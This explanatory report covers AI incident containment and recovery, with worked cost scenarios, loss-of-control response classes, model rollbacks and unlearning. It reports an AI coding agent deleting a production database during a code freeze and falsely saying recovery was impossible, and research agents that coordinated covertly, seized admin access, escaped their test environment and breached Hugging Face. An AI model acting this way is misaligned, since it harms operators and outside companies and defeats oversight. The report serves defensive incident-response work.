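Staff can contain part of a system only if someone has already built a control for that part. If an agent reads and writes stock records with a single all-purpose credential, for example, staff can't make its access read-only. They can only leave it with full access or remove its access entirely. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The experts ranked finer permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities, and incident response frameworks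 and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from these recommendations.

Requiring human approval lets an agent keep working but stops it from doing serious damage by itself. Cybersecurity Dive reports that security agencies from five countries recommend it for actions where errors have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. Human approval works badly for frequent actions. If a planning agent makes 300 tool calls a night and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes ten hours, while checking only the six that ship goods takes 12 minutes.

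### The warehouse scenario

The institute's shipping scenario involves three companies. Company A developed the model, Company B provides the AI system, and Company C uses the planning agent to make production plans and ship goods. In the bad version, the warehouse line starts up at night, and the shipment is complete before Company C's staff notice. Company A reports that its model is normal, and Company B mentions an unexpected command. Nobody finds the cause, and Company C returns to its conventional, human-operated systems.

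In the good version, software that analyses the agent's logs finds the planted command in the report, and a policy engine blocks the shipment while other operations continue. Localised control works well in this easy case, where the software has already found the cause, but staff often have to act before they know the cause.

In a hypothetical version of the case, Company C stops the first truck at the gate but has no trace of how the agent came to order the shipment. The staff think there is a 70% chance that the fault is in the source (the outside report), a 20% chance that it is in the agent's memory, and a 10% chance that it is in the model. They have three options for the rest of the night, with costs in thousands of dollars. Isolating the source costs 5, because the agent has to plan without the latest reports. Isolating both the source and the memory costs 20, because the agent also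 loses track of unfinished work. Stopping the agent costs 100. If the staff leave the faulty part running, the agent ships more goods, at a further cost of H.

The expected loss is the cost of the measure plus the probability of missing the fault times H:

| Measure | Expected loss | H = 50 | H = 200 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the source | 5 + 0.3H | **20** | 65 | 605 |
| Isolate the source and the memory | 20 + 0.1H | 25 | **40** | 220 |
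| Stop the agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

Isolating the source alone is best if H is below 75, isolating both the source and the memory is best if H is between 75 and 800, and stopping the agent is best if H is above 800. These thresholds depend on the staff's guesses about which part is faulty. If the chance of a faulty model were 5% and the chance of a faulty source 75%, stopping the agent would be best only if H were above 1,600. But if nobody can set an upper limit on H, perhaps because the warehouse holds dangerous chemicals, even a small chance of missing the fault can justify stopping the agent.

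Now suppose a trace shows where the fault lies before the staff choose. They would isolate the source in 70% of cases, isolate the source and the memory in 20%, and stop the agent in 10%. The expected loss is:

0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 17.5

This is the best they can do if H is at least 100. Below that, tolerating a faulty model would be better than stopping the agent. Knowing the cause saves 22.5 when H is 200 and 82.5 when H is 2,000, so good observation is more valuable when H is larger. Localised control is the best choice only when the possible harm is bounded or the staff know the cause.

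Company C could also stop the agent briefly and investigate. If a full stop costs 100 over an eight-hour night, one hour costs 12.5. If the staff are sure to find the fault within that hour, their expected loss is at most 30, which is lower than if they act without investigating, whether H is 200 or 2,000. With H at 200, a brief stop is still better as long as the investigation takes less than about 1.8 hours.

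### Shared weights and hidden dependencies

The warehouse example assumes that a fault affects only one agent. But if 40 agents run on the same model version, a fault in its weights is present in all of them. Isolating the agent that misbehaved leaves the fault in the other 39. Switching the model version disrupts all 40, including those that have caused no trouble.

A single customer may be unable to tell that other customers have the same fault. If it appears in one run in 10,000, a company that makes 20 runs a day would expect to see it about once every 500 days. A provider that handles a million runs a day would expect about 100 cases daily, so it can much better judge whether to withdraw the model. Switching to another version may not help, because the new one may have the same fault, as happened with the goblin fault in GPT-5.5.

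Agents can also depend on one another in ways that nobody planned. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the guidance from the five countries' agencies, describes a procurement agent whose output other agents trust. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. Disconnecting the tool would close the attacker's way in, but the other agents might keep using supplier details they had already accepted. Responders need a record of every hand-off between agents to find the ones affected.

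In another of the guidance's examples, a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the old approval after an attacker takes over one of its components. The same design could make containment fail. If staff revoke a permission at 2:10 a.m. and the agent doesn't check again until it restarts at 8 a.m., it can keep using that permission for almost six hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that attackers can steal secret keys that several agents share. Sharing a key makes it harder to stop only one agent, because revoking the key cuts off every agent that uses it.

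Nimura points out that some dependencies lie outside the organisation. Company C can disconnect an outside search service, but it can't repair that service or find out who else has received the same poisoned report. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies have something to contain.

### Who may order a stop

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, asks who can make the "no-go" decision to pause or stop operations. Organisations answer this differently. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, an AI engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for it, lawyers advise, and communications staff are notified. This is sensible when the team has an hour to spare, but a planning agent could ship many goods while the team tries to reach a lawyer at night.

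The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, authorises the response team to take the steps it considers necessary to contain an incident. A high-risk incident can also involve the executive office, public relations staff and elected officials. The template doesn't make clear whether the team has to wait for them before containing the incident, so an agency that adopts it should settle this.

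A reasonable approach is to require more authority for decisions where a mistake would do more harm. In the warehouse example, a needless one-hour stop costs $12,500, so Company C could let any trained night supervisor order one. It could require the incident commander's approval to extend the stop beyond two hours, or to withdraw a model that 40 agents use. Restarting should require more authority than stopping, because a premature restart can bring the harm back. Managers should also avoid punishing a supervisor for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary, because other supervisors may then hesitate to order one.

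The authority to contain part of a system is of little use without access to its controls. If Company B alone can change the model version, Company C's supervisor can only request a change. The contract should therefore specify how quickly Company B must respond at night and which controls Company C can use without Company B's help.

### Short-term containment plans

Brennen writes that understanding an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that describes what to do with the system during that time. Microsoft adds that an investigation may never isolate a single defect, because the training data, fine-tuning, retrieved material and user's context may produce the problem together.

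Company C's plan might disconnect the agent from outside reports and its memory, and require a person to approve every shipment. If the agent still tried to ship goods that no customer had ordered, the night supervisor would stop it. The plan should also give each measure a time limit. San José's template gives examples of an emergency workaround that staff remove after four hours and a temporary one that they remove after two weeks. Without a limit, a restriction may stay long after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, or somebody may lift it because it is inconvenient.

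Brennen also wants response policies to give guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction", meaning when to watch a system and when to intervene. Watching the planning agent for another night might reveal where the command came from, but Company C could lose another truckload of goods. Running a copy of the agent in a simulated warehouse could provide much of the same evidence without that risk.

People also have to do the work while the agent is restricted. The City of San José's template makes management responsible for providing an alternative or backup when a critical AI system is compromised. People will usually be slower than the agent. If the agent processes 300 orders a night and a clerk can process 12 an hour, two clerks will finish 192 in eight hours. The plan should therefore specify which orders come first, and the clerks should practice regularly enough to be able to do the job.

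The AI Safety Institute overlooks this in its own scenario. After the containment succeeds, Company C's managers are reassured enough to expand the agent's autonomy and allow unmanned operation at night. The next time the agent has to stop, nobody will be there to take over. If this raised the cost of a full stop from 100 to 300, stopping the agent, which is the company's safest option, would be the best choice only when H exceeded 2,800, instead of 800.

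### A control channel that the agent can't alter

In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being stopped. An agent without this tendency can also disable a control if its permissions allow it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent deletes the logs. With the same access, it might also be able to delete the settings that limit its own behaviour.

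The isolated control interface that the institute recommends should therefore work through a system that the agent uses but can't administer, such as the one that issues its credentials or the warehouse's own software. Blocking the agent's account in that system is reliable only if the agent can't remove the block, create another account or persuade an unblocked agent to place the order.

Company C could also issue permissions that expire after ten minutes unless the control system renews them. If the control system broke down, the agent would lose its access automatically. Cutting off access is a good default for a warehouse, where it usually results in a late delivery. It could be dangerous in a system that keeps a power grid stable, where a better default might be to hold the last safe settings and call an operator.

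The control channel is an attractive target because anyone who takes it over can stop every agent or lift every restriction. One precaution is to let a single person impose a restriction but require two people to lift it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches for agents and tells government bodies to secure the associated tools, logs and data. Otherwise, someone who has copied a stopped agent's credentials may still be able to use them.

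### When ordinary containment fails

A company can use these measures only while it still controls the computers its agents run on. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do when nobody controls them. The paper uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher proposes a response only for the extremely costly cases. To make the impossible cases less likely, he recommends preparations such as a physical way to shut down power generation that a cyberattack alone cannot bypass.

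The proposed response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental case, for example, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to oversee, as in a stock market flash crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, meaning automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like those that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. Responders should then impose increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

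| Class | Accidental case | Adversarial case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of AI against the rogue system |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response |
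| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher separates containing a threat from neutralising it, because responders who lift restrictions too early could have to start over. He imagines a rogue system that hides copies of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the system when restrictions ease. He also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a compromised breaker disconnects the AI systems it controls.

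Class 0 mostly consists of ordinary containment measures, and companies could adopt much of it now. The exception is using AI against a rogue system, which seems out of place in the mildest class. Gruetzemacher later writes that an AI built to hunt a rogue one would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

Classes 1 and 2 are highly speculative. The paper is conceptual and tests none of its measures. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear, that the distinction between circuit breakers and escalation is underdeveloped, and that he leaves out detection and verification. This omission is a serious gap because responders can't choose between a circuit breaker and escalation until they know whether the AI system is working against them. Company C has a similar problem when it doesn't know which part of its agent is faulty, but a mistaken Class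 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures is justified when the damage from the incident roughly exceeds the damage the measures would cause. If this means damage already done, it is the wrong test, because a shutdown can't undo it. As with an ordinary alert, responders should weigh the damage a measure would cause against the expected harm it would prevent. For example, a shutdown that cost $1 trillion and had a 5% chance of preventing a disaster would be worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $20 trillion. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability or size of such a disaster.

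## Restoring a system after an AI incident

Containment doesn't undo damage already done. After the planning agent has shipped 400 units that nobody ordered, Company C has to restore the agent, correct the stock records, recover the goods, and help the customers who can no longer get what they ordered. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others, so each needs its own test.

| To restore | Company C has recovered when | How to check |
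|---|---|---|
| The AI system | The agent does its normal work and no longer obeys the planted command | Rerun the original context and a set of ordinary tasks, several times each |
| Outside systems | Stock records match the shelves and no false order is pending | Count the stock, and compare open orders with the sales database |
| People and firms harmed | Each has the goods, a correction or compensation | List those affected from the trace, then ask them |

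The people harmed are the easiest to neglect, because the company's own software doesn't show whether they have recovered. Revision 3 of NIST's incident response guide covers notifying affected customers and explaining publicly what the organisation is doing to recover, but these steps don't fix the harm itself, such as an order that still hasn't arrived.

### Going back to an earlier model

The quickest way to restore a model is usually to roll it back to a version that worked. The company needs a saved copy of that version but doesn't need to know what caused the incident. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it withdrew the update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

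Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. A/B tests are poor at detecting sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. The training had a similar weakness because the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

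The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started a rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day. Some people may therefore have used the flattering model for up to five days, although OpenAI had the previous version throughout.

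OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Changes like these are necessary because a rollback doesn't remove the cause, and the flattery might well have come back if OpenAI had trained the next update in the same way.

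A rollback also discards any improvements in the update, which in this case were meant to include better use of memory and fresher data. The older version may also have a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before this update. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile recommends testing previous models regularly. A company that does this would know before an emergency whether its fallback is fit to use.

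The rollback did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice, for example by quitting a job. OpenAI describes no attempt to find or contact such users.

### Cleaning up documents and memory

Rolling back a model does not fix a fault in the text it reads. Company I can repair its call centre chatbot by restoring the original wording of one FAQ entry, but the company still has to decide whether to honour the free returns the chatbot has already promised.

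An agent's memory is harder to clean, because the agent may have rewritten the planted instruction in its own words. Staff should first save the contaminated memory as evidence. If each memory entry records its source, they can then delete everything that came from report 88. Otherwise, they can restore a copy from before the agent read the report and put back the legitimate entries made since.

A filter can reduce the harm while this work goes on. Company I could block any answer containing "returns are free", but the chatbot might tell the next customer that she "won't pay a penny to send it back". Microsoft describes such block lists as triage tools, not durable solutions. A filter also leaves the fault in place, so it will reappear in any product that uses the same model or documents without the filter.

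### Why training records matter

In the AI Safety Institute's scenario about mislabelled data, the fault is in the model's weights. Company E fine-tuned Company D's model for Company F, whose system then gives a partner incorrect instructions. Company E has no training logs, so it can't trace the bad labels. In the version where the response goes well, Company E has kept its training history and records of where its data came from, so software finds the mislabelled examples and restores the model to a safe state.

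The institute doesn't explain how the software would correct the model. The options depend on what Company E has kept.

| Company E kept | It can | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished model | Go back to Company D's model, or filter the answers | Going back loses everything the fine-tuning added |
| Versions saved during training | Test each one and use the last good one | There may be no good one if Company E mixed all its sources together from the start |
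| The training data, separated by source | Retrain with a different source left out each time, until the errors stop | Five sources may take five runs, and the method fails if two sources share the error |
| The data, with the origin and history of each label | Correct the labels and retrain | The result is a new model that needs full testing |

Correcting the labels is often better than deleting the examples. If one supplier swapped the labels "urgent" and "routine" on 2,000 orders for spare parts, and Company E has no other examples of such orders, deleting these would leave the model with none to learn from. NIST's draft profile notes that an organisation may need to change or add to its data after an incident. It also calls for records of when a model was trained, with which settings and on which version of the dataset.

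Retraining takes longest if the fault is in the base model, because only Company D can fix that, and Company E must then repeat its fine-tuning. Correcting the model doesn't withdraw the instructions Company F has already sent, so its staff have to find these in the logs and correct them with the partner.

### Does unlearned material come back?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data by adjusting a trained model, which takes much less computation than retraining a large one. Company E would still need to know which examples to remove, and removing the influence of a wrong label doesn't train the model to produce the right one.

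Research from 2026 gives good reason to doubt that unlearned material is gone. To save memory, companies often compress a model before deployment through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Four bits allow only 16 values per weight. If neighbouring values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both numbers round to 0.5, so compression cancels the change. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, found that standard unlearning methods often make changes too small to survive 4-bit quantization. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery rates above 80% for forgotten knowledge in some settings.

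*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a model with eight billion weights and found that 4-bit quantization restored forgotten content even in models that had passed checks at higher precision. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to quantization. When a model was resistant, its accuracy collapsed on the material it was supposed to keep.

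Some unlearning methods survive quantization better. Abitante and colleagues make the unlearning changes in a small set of added weights, where they are large enough to survive. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word recall of forgotten text low after 4-bit quantization. Its score for knowledge of the forgotten material, where lower is better, fell from 30.90 to 25.48 on a test using books but rose from 19.37 to 28.80 on one using news. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) still described many unlearning methods as vulnerable. Most of this research concerns facts and passages of text, so it is only indirect evidence about a model that has learned to misclassify orders.

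A company that relies on unlearning should at least test the compressed model that its customers will use. A more demanding test is to try to teach the model the material again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) trains an unlearned model on the forgotten examples and does the same with a reference model that had not been trained on them before. If the unlearned model learns them much faster, it probably still contained them. Making the reference model requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so this test is more practical for researchers than for a company in the middle of an incident.

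### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's production database, which according to SaaStr contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to make no changes. But Replit used the same database for development and production, so the agent had direct access to the live data, and nothing in Replit's design could enforce a freeze.

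Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it admitted running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when its queries came back empty. It also told him that Replit's rollback could not restore a database. In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin says he was told that recovery was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

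The agent's answer contradicted Replit's documentation, which states that a rollback includes "any database changes", according to The Stack. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that backups allowed a one-click restore of the whole project and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but Masad's explanation suggests that it may simply have produced a plausible answer without the relevant information. Either way, a customer who believed the answer might have given up on data that could still be restored.

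The agent's confession deserves the same caution as its claim about recovery. People tend to believe an admission of guilt because a person rarely has a reason to invent one, but a language model can produce an apology as easily as a denial. "Panicked" describes a human state, and the published accounts don't confirm that it describes what the model computed. The number of lost records also appears in the agent's statement. An investigator could check that number against the backup and the command against the server's log. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known better, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

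LatestLY reports that the agent had also invented 4,000 fictional users, so counting the restored records would not have been enough to confirm the recovery. Lemkin's team would have needed to check a sample of the records against another source, such as the companies' own websites.

Replit says it has separated development databases from production ones and that its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. Masad also promised a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed this but pointed out that it would not truly enforce a code freeze. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

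According to Replit's documentation, its checkpoints save the project's files, the conversation and the agent's memory as well as the database. That makes a rollback more complete, but it could also remove the conversation in which the fault occurred, so an investigator should copy that first. Restoring a production database works differently and can go back 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's Replit plan. Neither period is long enough to undo all the damage if an agent corrupts a few records a day for two months before anyone notices.

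### Undo logs and actions that nobody can undo

Restoring a whole database from a backup also erases the legitimate changes made since the backup. An undo log avoids this by recording the old and new values each time an agent changes something. Suppose an agent enters the wrong delivery address for 400 customers, and 12 of them correct it the next morning. Software can use the log to restore the old address for the 388 customers whose records still have the agent's value, and refer the other 12 to a person. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

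Staging an action means preparing it without letting it take effect immediately. For example, a database can mark records as deleted but keep them for 30 days, or a mail server can hold an agent's messages before sending them. If a faulty agent writes 600 emails an hour and staff notice after 40 minutes, 400 have gone out. A 30-minute hold would reduce that to 100. A hold helps little if nobody checks the messages until the next day.

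Some AI actions can't be reversed, although SaaStr concludes that all of them should be. A company can ask for the return of a mistaken payment, but the recipient may have spent the money. It can correct a false statement by sending a second email, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody's medical record once the recipient has read it. After such a disclosure, recovery means compensating the person harmed and limiting further disclosure. Companies should therefore sort an agent's tools by whether staff can reverse their effects, and require approval before the agent uses any tool whose effects they can't reverse.

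### When to switch the system back on

NIST tells organisations to fix the root causes of an incident before returning a restored system to production, and to use criteria to decide when to declare recovery over. Four conditions seem reasonable for an AI system. The table applies them to Company C's planning agent.

| Condition | Good evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cause removed | Staff have removed the planted command from the documents and memory, and outside reports can no longer trigger a shipment | The agent's assurance that it will ignore such commands |
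| Failure not reproduced | Enough clean reruns of the original context, including reworded versions of the command | One clean run |
| Monitoring added | Software matches every shipment with a customer's order | A filter for the command's exact wording |
| Named person approves | The incident commander signs and dates a decision that cites the evidence | Nobody objects |

Testing can seldom rule out a rare fault. The arithmetic used for replays implies that an agent making 300 runs a night would need about 330,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it will fail less than once a year on average. Monitoring therefore has to cover the remaining risk. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of repair, with explicit criteria for ending it. Company C could require a person to approve the agent's first 500 shipments, and lift the requirement only if all of them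 matched real orders.

If a company restarts an agent with fewer permissions because nobody could identify the cause of the incident, the approval should record the cause as unknown. Otherwise, staff may later treat the matter as closed and restore the permissions. A restart doesn't show that the problem is over. At OpenAI in July 2026, the problem recurred after a restart.

The person who approves the restart needs the authority to refuse, even when the test results are good. In the GPT-4o case, expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the measurements, but the launch went ahead despite their doubts. If a warehouse supervisor says that the repaired agent's plans still look odd, the incident commander should be able to keep it switched off while someone finds out why.

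## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Both companies have published long accounts of their responses, so the case is a good test of observability and controllability as criteria.

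### From the first alert to the shutdown

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board on an internal service that supplies software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

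Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that somebody or something had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours of opening the incident. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

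The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next decisive alert came on 19 July, when the monitoring tool reported odd behaviour by accounts linked to the package service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym that afternoon. On 20 July, they blocked it completely, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and connected their case with Hugging Face's.

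By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. But OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) on 29 July.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym, 19 July | 22 days, with a break after the outage |
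| Rebuilt service online, 6 July, 01:16 UTC | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | Decisive alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Decisive alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 days |
| Decisive alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin stopping ExploitGym, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Decisive alert, 19 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

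Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* criticises OpenAI for how long it took to notify the victim. By OpenAI's own dates, it told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and on the same day it recognised the connection. Almost all the delay was therefore in noticing the break-in.

During the five and a half hours on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

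### What staff saw and misjudged

On 27 June, the agents were observable and controllable. Responders had found the message board, knew which evaluation was responsible and could presumably have stopped it. The AI Safety Institute's scheme would therefore put the system in the Ideal quadrant, even though OpenAI's decision that day was probably its worst of the incident. Neither criterion covers whether people draw the right conclusion from what they see.

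The on-call staff had some excuse, because an alert about hacking is weak evidence of a problem when agents are taking a hacking test. But the test didn't call for agents to exchange messages or use a shared service to reach other parts of the network. This would probably count as a control incident, or at least a near-miss, under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October.

Stopping would also have been cheap compared with the possible harm. Suppose a day's pause cost OpenAI $50,000 in delayed work and a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than half a percentage point. But a pause might not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI could have restarted the same models on the same tasks a few days later.

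After the outage, responders treated the package service as the faulty part, so they removed a shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. These were sensible repairs, but the evaluations resumed with a highly persistent model and with tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Closing one route didn't stop agents that couldn't finish their tasks in the intended way from probing for another.

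Under localised control, staff can contain a part quickly and competently but choose the wrong part, a weakness that the institute's scenarios don't show. In early July, it would have been better to contain the combination of that model and that evaluation.

Poor communication also affected the decision to resume. OpenAI writes that, at the time, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detection and response. On-call staff had found the board eight days before the outage investigation, and another team had seen similar activity in May. The company already had the information, so more logging would not have solved this problem. The evaluations would probably have stayed off if OpenAI had required evidence that the cause was gone before restarting them.

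### Records that nobody read

From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI was recording the agents' actions and reasoning, and the models often wrote openly about trying to cheat. The company already had software that read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but had used it mainly on models that helped its own engineers write code. It supervised the research runs less closely, even though the models in them lacked many of the safeguards that customers' models have.

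OpenAI missed another chance on 17 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in the day before, and OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the connection emerged three days later. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, like the three companies in the institute's call centre scenario.

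Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation and found that some data was missing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover those timestamps with the time and computing power available, so they estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time. Many transcripts also had small gaps, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and erased recent activity.

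These gaps made the incident harder to reconstruct, but they don't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice it. The transcripts were complete enough that anyone who read them would have seen unauthorised activity.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, although it had no access to the agents' reasoning and didn't know whose agents they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several signals taken together revealed the break-in. Considering signals together helps because each may be innocent by itself. For example, a server might contact an unfamiliar website after a routine update, and an employee might use a credential from a new location. If both events involve the same server within ten minutes, an innocent explanation is less likely.

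The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so readers can't work out from it how long detection took. The company's listed improvements include paging a responder within minutes of a serious alert, on any day of the week. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, so the earlier arrangements were probably slower.

The responders then had to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. The extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* list about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, from 9 to 13 July. The agents were inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days of that period. At one minute per cluster, a person would need about 105 hours, or 13 working days, to review them all. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and finished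 in hours. These agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with leading models accessed over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

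METR and Redwood's reviewers had the same problem at first, even though they were working at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI solved it by giving them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. It also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. An ordinary company can't count on such help during an incident. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. This seems right, although smaller companies may lack the hardware.

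Hugging Face could cut off the agents, but they had already gained high-level access to several groups of servers, so limiting the repair to one machine would have been risky. The company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. According to *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

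### Judging each stage

| Stage | Observability | Controllability | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Good: responders found the message board and its source | Probably good, but staff chose not to stop the run | Misjudged data |
| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Good for the damaged service, poor for the agents' behaviour | Fast, but limited to the service | Data that didn't reach the leaders |
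| OpenAI, 8–19 July | Detailed records, with no monitor reading the reasoning | Unused, because nobody knew of the need | Unread data |
| OpenAI, 19–29 July | Good after the alert, apart from an incomplete list of models in use | Slow to start, then very broad | Missing inventory |
| Hugging Face, 11–16 July | Good for its own systems; the source was unknown | Able to cut off access, but with a large rebuild | Missing data about the attacker |

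The ratings are judgements based mainly on the companies' own accounts. They suggest that an evaluator who checked only OpenAI's record-keeping would have scored the company too highly. OpenAI needed a better decision rule on 27 June and, from 8 July, someone or something to read the records.

Missing the last checkpoint was a more ordinary failure. OpenAI says the checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why staff overlooked it. A company can't be sure it has stopped every copy of a model if it doesn't know which copies are running, however good its shutdown tools are.

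### A monitor tested in hindsight

OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The page would therefore have come by early on 10 July, more than nine days before the alert that led to the shutdown. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents' reasoning was explicit. But the agents first reached the internet on 8 July, so the page might still have come too late to prevent that.

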